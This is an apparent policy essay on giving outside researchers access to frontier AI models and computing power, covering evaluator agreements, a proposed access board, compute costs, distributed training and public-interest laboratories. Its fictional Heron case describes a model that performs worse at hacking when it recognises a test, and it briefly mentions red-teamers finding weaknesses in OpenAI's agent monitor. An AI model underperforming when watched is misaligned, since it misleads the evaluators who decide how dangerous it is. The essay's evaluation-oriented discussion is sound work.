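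| Control over publication | Anthropic can make narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

METR's first report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose this and to list important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore have METR's word as well as Anthropic's, but the redactions prevent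 them from checking METR's reasoning for themselves.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR's first assessment of OpenAI covers a single large training run, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees (reproduced in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

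thezvi concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, and notes that none of the four assessors will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The published terms support him. Still, narrow access can produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

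Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

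### A board to allocate access

An independent board could decide who studies unreleased models. Shevlane suggested a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, sort models into tiers, with strict conditions for the most capable. Neither proposal would by itself give researchers a right to appeal a rejection or publish their findings, so a research board would need its own rules for both.

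Each company would sign up for three years and set aside a fixed amount of computing time and staff help, but would have no vote on applications. The companies would pay into a common fund so that none paid its own examiners directly. Anyone who worked for a company or held its shares could not judge an application concerning it.

The board would publish its criteria. Applicants would have to show that their research question matters to the public, that they are requesting only the access needed to answer it, and that they can keep what they see secure. The board would not count possible embarrassment to the company against an application. It would lend secure equipment to applicants who lacked it, because security rules could otherwise exclude everyone outside rich universities.

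A company could object in writing on security grounds. The board would first look for a safer version of the experiment and reject the application only if it found none. Either side could appeal to people who had not made the original decision, and the board would publish a summary of its reasons. If a company suspected a leak, it could suspend access immediately but would have five working days to convince the board. A government order could still end access. Asawa and Gonzalez cite a US directive to suspend access to the Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

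Researchers would have the right to publish whatever they found. The company would have four weeks to request redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as working attacks and unpublished training methods, and the board would decide on those requests. As in Transluce's agreement, the researchers could say what access they had requested but not received. If redactions removed important evidence, a second team would read the full version and say publicly whether it supported the conclusions. This would partly solve the problem with METR's report on Anthropic, because readers would have two independent judgements instead of one.

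Participating companies would also promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith work. Such work would mean testing only systems the researcher has permission to test, taking no more data than needed to demonstrate a flaw, and reporting the flaw privately before publishing it. The promise would have to override conflicting terms of service, because a researcher who distils a small model from a large one to study what the small one picks up might otherwise break a ban on building competing systems. The promise should also cover people who find flaws through the public product without applying to the board, and employees who answer the board's questions.

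A company can give up only its own legal claims against researchers. If a model under test broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the researcher, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. Only legislation could change that, and it should not protect carelessness.

### An application to study Heron

Inês Prado, a fictional researcher at a small public university, suspects that Heron performs worse at hacking when it recognises a test. If so, the company's scores understate the danger. She asks to compare Heron's activations during obvious tests and realistic tasks, then to suppress whatever pattern appears only in the tests. She also asks to study two versions saved during training, to see when the behaviour began, but she does not ask for the weights.

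The company objects that detailed activations could help someone reconstruct Heron, and that saved versions of the model would reveal how it was trained. The board lets Prado run her code on the company's computers, but only a score for each answer may leave them. It refuses her access to the saved versions. She appeals, and a different panel lets her examine the activations and the saved versions in the company's secure room, where a clean team will review her notes.

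Heron completes 31 of 100 hacking tasks when it appears to recognise a test, and 46 when Prado suppresses the pattern. The company asks her to remove both numbers and the pattern's location in the model. The board lets the company withhold the location but not the numbers. A second team reads the full account and confirms that the evidence supports her conclusion.

The scheme could still fail her in several ways. The process takes 17 weeks: three for the decision, two for the appeal, eight for the research and four for the review before publication. If the company plans to start selling access to Heron after 12 weeks, the public will learn the result five weeks after sales begin. The board could send urgent findings to regulators early, but Prado would then have to vouch for results that nobody else had checked.

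The company could also give her a different version of Heron from the one it sells. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would expose a substitution only if someone independent of the company could take the fingerprint from the model serving customers. Even with the right model, suppressing the pattern might have changed more than Heron's response to tests, so she would need to check its performance on unrelated tasks. Better access also does not remove a problem that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), which is that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the settings of the test.

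The board may struggle to find members. Few people know enough about frontier models to judge Prado's application, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. If her result embarrasses the company, the company can leave the scheme when its three years are up.

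## Supplying computing power outside the largest companies

Prado could study Heron only because a board made its developer give her access. A researcher with enough computing power could train her own model and study it without asking anyone. Without that computing power, she can read a company's published methods but cannot use them to build a model. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that companies produced more than 90% of the notable models it tracked for 2025.

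### What a training run costs

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A simple rule gives the approximate total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. Multiplying the weight by a number and adding the result to a running total takes two operations, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Some large models use only part of their weights for any one token, so only those weights are included in the calculation.

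Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a realistic sustained rate. A thousand such chips would finish in 2.1 million seconds, or about 24 days. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, the 583,000 chip-hours would cost about $1.2 million.

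Frontier runs are hundreds of times larger. Epoch AI estimates, in figures reproduced on the website *Power & grid demand*, that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 600 times the example. The same thousand chips would need 40 years, and renting them would cost about $700 million. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, so the largest runs since then may well have taken more. But newer models do not always take more computing than older ones. In the same list, GPT-5 is at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the figure for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

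Besides renting computing power for the final training run, a developer pays for staff, data, failed attempts and the many small experiments that come before that run.

*Public Intelligence* argues that the large companies exaggerate this barrier. It proposes that an industrial consortium pay for open models, at a tiny cost to each member, and points out that investors already give dozens of startups with few concrete ideas about ten times what the leading Chinese models arguably cost to train. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. Ten million dollars at $2 an hour buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than eight times the example but only about a seventieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A consortium could therefore easily afford a useful model, but matching the largest training runs would take a commitment on the scale of a national laboratory.

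### Public supercomputers

Governments can buy chips and give researchers time on them. The table shows how long some public machines in Europe would take to complete one run if each used all its chips, at the same 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. The last row is a hypothetical company cluster.

| Machine | Chips | 70-billion-weight example | Run the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo's LISA upgrade, Italy | 1,328 | 18 days | 30 years |
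| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 4.5 days | 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 1 day | 20 months |
| Company cluster | 100,000 | 6 hours | 5 months |

The figure for Leonardo comes from the *COMPUTE INDEX* by State of AI, which expected users to get access in the summer of 2026. Isambard-AI cost the British government £225 million, according to Electrical Review's *NGED delivers 5 MW grid connection to UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025). Europe's public machines can therefore train respectable models, but even on JUPITER, a training run like Grok 4's would take the whole machine for well over a year, leaving no time for other users.

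No public machine works that way, because its operators have to share it among users. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the European Union and its member states buy supercomputers, lets startups and small companies apply for free computing time. They can get up to 50,000 chip-hours through a fast track, about a twelfth of what the 70-billion-weight example needs. Larger requests require a fuller review.

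In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has relied more on computing power from partners. In January 2024 it launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers with computers, data and models that government and private partners provide. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. In September 2026 the foundation announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the operations centre with a partner in Texas, and Bruch reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026) that the operations centre will receive $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, too little to buy many chips, and it pays for coordination, a national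 website, training and support.

NSF takes a similar approach in a $100 million programme for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, companies and charities build and operate the computers. In NSF's announcement, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the partners could reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. That may be true, but the hubs' capacity will depend on what the partners choose to contribute.

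NAIRR's future is also uncertain. As of September it had no permanent status in law, although MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that senators from both parties had reintroduced a bill to establish it. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget request would cut NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, though Congress makes the final decision.

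Much larger sums have gone to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific problems. On 8 October 2026, eleven companies pledged it $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. The pledges consist of software tools and credits for computing time. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House did not say over what period the companies would deliver them, how agencies would divide them or how their value was calculated. A credit priced at the full commercial rate may cost the donor far less than its face value.

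Computing credits give a researcher less power over AI if she spends them on querying a company's finished model than if she spends them on chip time, which would let her build models herself. Even with chip time, she may hesitate to publish something embarrassing about the company that supplies it.

### Sharing out scarce chip time

An allocator has to choose between helping many people a little and helping a few people a lot. The 583,000 chip-hours in the example could train one model, or they could give each of a hundred teams an eight-chip server for a month. That is enough for a team to fine-tune models or study how they work, but not to train a large one.

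India shows the disagreement. Singh reports in *India's AI compute race* that the government offers startups, researchers and agencies subsidised time on more than 38,000 chips at about ₹65 an hour. If all the chips were as fast as an H100, the example would cost about ₹38 million, or roughly $400,000. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its chips on a few deserving developers because scale matters so much at the frontier. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would give researchers in safety and in multilingual language processing a basic allowance with little paperwork. He worries that first come, first served allocation rewards institutions that are already good at writing proposals.

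Subsidies alone have not given universities much of the pool. In Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch*, Ram Kumar Kakani, the vice-chancellor of RV University, says academia's share has been very small and suggests attaching a set number of chip-hours to every public research grant. This seems the best of the proposals for ordinary research, since scientists who had won a grant would not have to compete again for chip time. It would not produce a frontier model, because Balaji is right that someone must concentrate the chips to build one.

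Whoever allocates computing time also has some power over safety, because they know who wants it and what for, and can set conditions before granting it. Klosowski, who has an interest in the matter as the founder of a company that builds shared AI infrastructure, wants NSF to write safeguards into its funding terms. Each project would record who authorised the work and what resources it used, and every participant would know who could pause the project.

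An allocator could also ask for more information from applicants seeking larger grants. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 50,000 chip-hours provide 7 × 10^22 FLOP, far too little to train a frontier model from scratch. But even a small grant can be risky if the applicant starts from an existing model, because further training can add dangerous abilities, as it did with GLM-5.3. Applicants should therefore state on the application form which model they will start from and what new abilities they want the training to produce. For a large or risky project, the allocator could require the model to be tested, as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, before anyone publishes the weights.

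Such conditions are harder to enforce once the work is finished, because a researcher who leaves with a copy of the weights can ignore them, and the allocator can do little except sue or refuse her next application. A government could also use the conditions as a political tool by denying chip time to people studying subjects it disliked. Published criteria and a right of appeal, as in the scheme for allocating access to Heron, would make that harder.

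### A commercial grid

Startups and universities could instead rent chips jointly. Data-centre operators prefer large customers on long contracts, so a small laboratory may struggle to get capacity even when it has the money. Anjney Midha, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, founded the company AMP in January 2026 to negotiate for many small customers at once. According to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), AMP uses investors' money to buy computing power from data-centre operators, and startups that join contribute further funds, data or models in return for access.

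AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) lists the French developer Mistral and the voice company ElevenLabs among the founding members. In May, AMP expected 200 megawatts of capacity to come online by the end of the year and aimed for 1.9 gigawatts within five years. Isambard-AI has a 5-megawatt connection, so 200 megawatts would power about forty machines like it. If they worked together perfectly, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under ten weeks.

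In October Midha appeared as the co-founder of National Compute, which is building a network it calls the National Compute Grid. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Politico report, says the network will combine Nvidia, AMD and Google chips at several suppliers. Customers will be able to pay for what they use, reserve capacity for larger projects or connect their own systems. The company promised $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission. The White House's list shows a pledge of the same size from AMP, so the two are probably the same venture or closely linked.

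National Compute says it has allocated 750 megawatts towards a target of 2 gigawatts by 2030. "Allocated" could mean that suppliers have promised the capacity but customers can't use it yet. The only dated figure for machines in operation is AMP's forecast of 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. The number of chips the grid's members used last month would be a more useful measure.

Despite its name, the National Compute Grid belongs to a private company, AMP, whose investors include venture capital firms, universities and pension funds. AMP is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It says it has set aside part of its profits to 2030, which it estimates at $500 million, mainly for direct payments to local communities. That would spread some profit, and the grid should help more companies build models. But nothing published gives members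 a vote on prices or on who goes first when chips run short. A university that relied on the grid would depend on one middleman instead of several large suppliers, and that middleman still buys from data-centre operators.

The company could attach safety conditions to the computing power it supplies, much as a public allocator can, but so far it has offered testing instead. Under its Grid Defense programme, government agencies can use an AI agent on the grid to test models before adopting them. The agencies keep their test procedures secret, partly so that advanced models do not learn to cheat, and researchers receive anonymised results. The laboratories then decide for themselves whether to release the model. The programme may help agencies buy more carefully, but it does not oblige members to test what they train on the grid. The operator of a commercial pool also has a reason to keep conditions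 light, because customers who dislike them can rent elsewhere.

### Training across many sites

People who each have a few chips could also train one model together over the internet, but slow communication between the chips is an obstacle. In ordinary training, every chip works on different text, and after each step the chips average the changes they have calculated for the weights. For the 70-billion-weight example, a copy of those changes is about 140 gigabytes. Inside a data centre, special cables carry it quickly. On a connection of one gigabit a second, a single transfer takes almost 19 minutes. If each step covers 4 million tokens, the run has 500,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take nearly 18 years.

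In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that makes the sites communicate much less often:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites compare their new weights with the starting ones and average the differences.
4. They apply the average to the starting weights, with some extra push in the direction of earlier updates, and begin again from the result.

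With 500 steps between exchanges, the example would need 1,000 transfers instead of 500,000, and they would take 13 days. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips trained this way did as well as groups that communicated at every step, though their largest model had only 400 million weights.

In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied computers on three continents, and up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, worked at once. The servers exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed them to a quarter of their size, which cut communication about 400-fold. The run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula.

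In March 2026, Covenant-72B reported what it called the largest distributed training run of its kind. The model has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Software scored each contribution before using it, because a careless or hostile participant could otherwise damage the shared model.

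Contributing to a training run like INTELLECT-1 still requires expensive equipment. The eight chips in one INTELLECT-1 server cost about $200,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues used. DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, and training a model with 70 billion weights takes roughly a terabyte of chip memory, or at least 14 H100s. Large companies can also use DiLoCo to connect data centres that are far apart, so although it lets more people take part, it may not narrow their distance from the frontier.

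Leaving data where it is also offers some privacy. Klosowski describes hospitals that train a shared model on a rare complication while each keeps its own patients' records. DiLoCo builds on this older technique, called federated learning. But Klosowski notes that NIST, the US standards agency, has documented that an attacker can sometimes recover details of the data from the updates or the finished model. Combining the updates so that nobody sees any one hospital's contribution reduces the risk from the updates, but not the risk from the finished model.

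### Models that nobody holds in full

Everyone who takes part in a DiLoCo run ends up with the weights, so the group cannot decide afterwards to keep them private. A different design gives each participant only a few consecutive layers of the model. Each receives the previous participant's output, does its share of the calculation and passes on the result. The company Pluralis Research is developing models of this kind, which the participants would train and run together without any of them holding a complete copy.

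A participant might try to collect the other parts over time. The network can make this harder by regularly scrambling the connections between parts. Suppose one participant multiplies its input by a table of numbers A, and the next multiplies the result by B. The network can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, where M is a random table and M⁻¹ reverses its effect. The model behaves as before, because BM⁻¹MA = BA, but a part stolen before the change no longer fits one stolen after it.

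This protects well against a single dishonest participant. It could also protect the model's safeguards, since nobody could fine-tune them away without the others' help. The group could sell access to the model and share the income, and no member could take the model and keep the income for themselves.

Splitting a model among participants protects much less against someone who secretly runs many of the computers. Suppose a network splits a model into ten parts and gives each part to three participants in case one goes offline. If it assigns places at random and one person controls a third of them, that person has about a 3% chance of holding all ten parts. If the network reshuffles the places every week, the chance of holding all ten in at least one week of the year is nearly 80%. The group would have to check who its members are, and somebody would have to decide who may join.

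Dividing the weights also does not prevent harmful requests. A user who can ask the shared model for help with an attack does not need a copy of it, so the network must screen requests, and its participants must agree on who sets the rules. Users can also distil a smaller model from the shared model's answers. Every participant handles numbers derived from users' questions, which may reveal what they asked. The network is also slow. If ten participants are 40 milliseconds apart, each token takes at least 0.4 seconds, so a 500-token answer takes more than three minutes.

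This design gives the group more control over the model than publishing the weights would, but gives each individual less. It could suit universities that trust one another and want joint ownership of a model too risky to publish. A research commons, in which many institutions share computers and staff, could provide the vetted members the design needs. An anonymous network would get few of the safety benefits and might be unable to shut the model down if something went wrong.

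### Rules that watch large data centres

Some proposals for controlling frontier AI rely on training runs being visible. A run the size of Grok 4's needs tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a government can find the building and ask the operator what the customer is training. If the same run were spread across chips with thousands of owners in many countries, no single site would attract attention, and none of the operators could stop the run alone.

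Such runs remain far smaller than frontier ones. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A network would need about 12,500 servers like INTELLECT-1's to match Grok 4 in five months, even if it lost no time to communication. The largest open run grew about fivefold a year from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, close to the growth Epoch AI has measured at the frontier. Two runs are thin evidence for a trend, but they do not suggest that the gap is closing.

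This is a good reply to the fear that strangers on the internet will soon train a frontier model from scratch, but a weaker one to the fear that someone will start from published weights. In 2025 Prime Intellect used scattered computers to improve an open model with 32 billion weights through reinforcement learning. That kind of training is easy to spread over the internet because a model can attempt thousands of tasks on separate machines that only need to send back the results. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability in a similar way. A group could do the same with a downloaded model without a large data centre or a training run big enough to cross a legal threshold.

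For now, rules about data centres can therefore still cover the training of new frontier models, but they cannot make up for a mistaken decision to publish one.

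## Setting up a public-interest frontier laboratory

Computing power is of little use without people who know how to train a large model, and more and more of those people work for AI companies. To give them somewhere else to work, Asawa and Gonzalez propose non-profit institutions that would do their own frontier research, train researchers and officials, and share what they learn without publishing everything.

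### The case for new institutions

Asawa and Gonzalez claim that regulation will fail if expertise stays inside the laboratories. They cite the US directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, which they say hurt economic growth and had a debatable effect on safety. Even if miscommunication was to blame, they think the episode showed a need for people who understand frontier training, are independent of any company and can explain the technology to a government.

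It is hard to become such a person outside the companies. According to Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median OpenAI researcher works, and the company's staff use models months ahead of the best public ones. A professor who relies on published papers and public models is therefore learning about work the companies have already moved beyond.

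Asawa and Gonzalez also claim that open science needs new institutions, because universities lack the money to train the next generation properly or advance the frontier, and existing non-profits mostly evaluate what the companies have already built. They think these new institutions should operate between secrecy and unrestricted release, without having to publish the secrets that distinguish one laboratory's models from another's.

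Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, calls his version a research commons. In his essay of 1 July 2026, he says it would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, leading researchers, support staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and accepts that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes the smaller budget would push its researchers towards designs, safety methods and tests that those companies overlook.

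Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent, because its designers let anyone build on its protocols. The comparison is loose, since a protocol costs almost nothing to use once it exists, while each new frontier model is very expensive to build. In an essay for OpenUK, Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI startup Pleias, finds closer precedents in railways and electricity. No individual could afford to build those, and many countries turned to public utilities and cooperatives to keep monopolists from controlling them.

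The two proposals are not independent. Asawa and Gonzalez thank Konwinski for comments on their draft, and his Laude Institute is giving $3 million a year for five years to a new laboratory at Berkeley whose researchers will include Gonzalez.

### The Open Frontier meeting and what followed

Konwinski published his essay the day after Open Frontier, a meeting of researchers, executives and academics that Laude convened in San Francisco on 30 June. Heath (2026) reports in *The AI frontier is closing* that conversations centred on the talent, computing power and data concentrating in a few closed laboratories. Konwinski told participants that their own decisions would close the frontier. By his account, they resolved to create the commons he describes and to keep the frontier open. He gives no budget, host, director or deadline.

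So far Laude has mainly given grants. Laude Institute describes its funders as individual technologists, with Konwinski's $100 million pledge as the anchor. Its largest competition, Moonshots, began before the meeting. Eight teams received $250,000 each and six months to prepare for a much larger second round. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) puts the two rounds at about $44 million, including $17.25 million from NSF. This money can pay for good university projects, but dividing it among separate teams does not create a laboratory that can train large models.

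Other groups have related aims. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a non-profit that has $400 million committed and whose backers include France, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. In Canada, Mozilla has put $5 million into a project with Mila, a research institute, to help hospitals, charities and small companies run open models on their own machines. The project would spread the power to use AI, but it would not teach anyone how to train a frontier model.

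### Four ways to organise it

Nobody has written a complete constitution for any of the four main designs. The table gives the arrangement that would suit each one best.

| Design | Who pays | Who governs | What it publishes | How it secures weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One international laboratory | Member states, according to national income | A council of member states | Research by default, except dangerous results | At one guarded site |
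| Network of public laboratories | Each country pays for its own | Separate boards under shared international rules | Safety research, after the laboratories have checked one another's work | Each laboratory guards its own model |
| National research commons | One government, with philanthropists and companies | A board of researchers, funders and members of the public | Papers, code and data, and the weights of weaker models | At a central site where researchers run experiments remotely |
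| Industry consortium | Member companies, in money, chips and staff | The member companies | Weights, and perhaps data and code | By restricting access until publication |

The usual model for an international laboratory is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. European states founded it in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Each member has one vote on its council, and its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory could copy the funding and the votes but not the duty to publish, because AI results are more likely than particle physics results to help criminals. It would also need a treaty, which would be hard to negotiate because the countries with the most to contribute are competing hardest with each other.

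In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed several non-profit laboratories, rather than one, to work on safety and on defences against dangerous AI under international oversight. Several laboratories can check each other's results, and the work would continue if a government closed or took over the one in its country. But dividing the chips among them slows every large experiment. By the arithmetic used earlier, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in five months. Five laboratories with 20,000 chips each would have to combine their machines or wait more than two years.

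A legislature can create a national commons without waiting for a treaty, and the commons could join an international network later. But the legislature can also close the commons or steer it away from subjects the government dislikes.

A consortium could start soonest, since its members already own the chips. In Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, for example, Nvidia and several AI companies are developing open models together. *Public Intelligence* calls for an industrial consortium to supply computing power, but predicts that data will be harder to obtain than chips. Companies may be reluctant to share data that gives their own products an advantage. They also have little reason to pay for research that embarrasses them, so a consortium is better suited to producing open models than to training independent advisers.

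### What public projects have built so far

Four projects show what researchers outside the largest companies can do. The computing figures use the formula of six operations per weight per token, and the last column compares them with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Model | Main source of computing power | Weights and training tokens | Training FLOP | Grok 4 took about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | French public supercomputer | 176 billion; 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 1,300 times as much |
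| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle | 32 billion; about 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 450 times as much |
| Marin 32B (2025) | Chips provided by Google | 32 billion; 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 times as much |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public supercomputer | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 80 times as much |

French research agencies gave BLOOM computing time worth about €3 million. Chatham House calls the model comparable to GPT-3, although GPT-3 had come out two years earlier. PaLM, a large model that Google announced the same year as BLOOM, took about six times as much computation. Public projects have grown quickly since then but have fallen further behind. Apertus took sixteen times as much computation as BLOOM, while Grok 4 took about two hundred times as much as PaLM.

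Public-interest laboratories have published much more than the companies ahead of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the Swiss consortium behind Apertus released weights, data and training code. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined provides the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. That figure is weak evidence of how far Apertus is from the frontier, because the strongest open models come mostly from companies that publish weights without the data recipe.

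Marin, a project created by Stanford professor Percy Liang, makes its development process public as well as the finished model. Its researchers post planned experiments and then the results, including failures. *Marin* (Liang, 2026) presents the project as open development of frontier AI. Its 32-billion-weight model was trained with far less computing power than frontier models, but a student can learn from the project why a training run went wrong, practical knowledge that companies usually keep to themselves.

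OLMo has the clearest path to growth. Its developer, Ai2, received $152 million from NSF and Nvidia and began using its new computing system in May 2026 (Ai2, 2026). GeekWire reports that the project will build models for fields such as materials science, biology and energy. On 30 November Ai2 announced further open releases, covering model training, research agents and models that handle more than text.

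If Ai2 spent its $152 million award on nothing else, it could pay for seven projects like Trinity, an open model from the American startup Arcee. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, Arcee trained Trinity on 2,048 chips in 33 days, at a cost of about $20 million. A finished version nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on one test of agent tasks (91.9 against 93.3) but trailed it on a set of difficult science questions (76.3 against 89.2). A public laboratory with $152 million could build useful models, but its staff would not get first-hand experience of the largest training runs.

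### Mission and funding

OpenAI's history is a warning to anyone founding such a laboratory. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power. In 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, in which the original non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after negotiating conditions. Asawa and Gonzalez blame high costs, which they say forced laboratories with public-spirited aims to take investors' money and accept the conflicts of interest that came with it.

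OpenAI's stated mission, that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, was broad enough to fit almost any corporate structure. The founders of a new laboratory could write a narrower mission that commits it to studying frontier models, training people and publishing under a fixed rule. They could also bar it from issuing shares or giving any company exclusive rights to its work, and give an outside body a veto over changes to these terms. The laboratory would still need money for chips, and might have to close if it ran out.

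Asawa and Gonzalez therefore want governments, companies and philanthropists to support the institutions in perpetuity. An endowment could provide permanent support, but it would have to be about 25 times the laboratory's annual budget if the laboratory spent 4% of the endowment each year. If Ai2 spread its $152 million over five years, it would spend about $30 million a year, and sustaining that permanently would take an endowment of $760 million. A laboratory that spent $500 million a year would need $12.5 billion. Konwinski's $100 million would provide only $4 million a year.

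Investors have put larger sums into private laboratories. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites an Economist count of 29 new AI laboratories that together raised $23 billion. Only slightly more than half had published any code. Their investors expect a return, which a public laboratory could not offer.

Overlapping commitments would be more realistic than an endowment. Ten funders could each pay a tenth of the budget under ten-year agreements, with one agreement ending each year. If a funder lost interest, the laboratory would lose only a tenth of its income, and would have notice. Philanthropists and companies could place their money in a trust at the start, but a government cannot bind future legislatures so easily, as the proposal to cut NSF's budget by more than half shows. The laboratory should therefore be able to survive the loss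 of its public money, even if it has to do less.

Gifts in kind create a different dependence. In an NVIDIA post, Noah Smith, who leads the Ai2 project, explains why the company matters to the project by saying "we can't build the models without compute". A donor that supplies the chips can slow the laboratory down without dismissing anyone. Money the laboratory can spend with any supplier would protect it better.

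Stasenko would rather fund the commons by charging users to run its models. The income would pay for the next training run, and the users would govern the organisation as members govern a credit union. The laboratory would no longer depend on donors, but customers would influence its research instead, and few customers want to pay for a study of why models deceive people. A rival could also host the published weights for less, because it would have no training costs to recover. Stasenko therefore proposes a licence requiring commercial hosts to share their revenue with the commons. That might work with large companies, which have reputations and assets to protect, but not with hosts in countries where the commons cannot enforce its licence.

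### The board and the publication rule

Laude's Moonshots competition shows how easily a small field can end up funding itself. The selection committee included academics and senior people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Bak-Coleman identified 13 academic members who he thought had probably applied, and found eight of them on winning teams, including one on two teams. He also worries that a company can influence research without corrupting anyone, by selecting researchers and topics that already suit it, much as the sugar industry might support honest scientists who study exercise and obesity.

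Bak-Coleman is an outspoken opponent of the government's wider science policy. In a small field, the best judges are also often among the best applicants. But even if committee members left the room when their own applications came up, their colleagues knew whose applications they were judging. A public laboratory could avoid this problem by barring anyone who allocates its money or chip time from receiving either in the same round. It could also limit how many board members have ties to AI companies and choose its chair from outside the industry.

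A board needs practical power as well as good rules. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board could not enforce its decision because the company depended on employees who stood to gain from its growth and on Microsoft, an investor that could hire them. A laboratory that had several funders and no shares to give its staff would be less exposed to this kind of pressure, although its staff could still leave.

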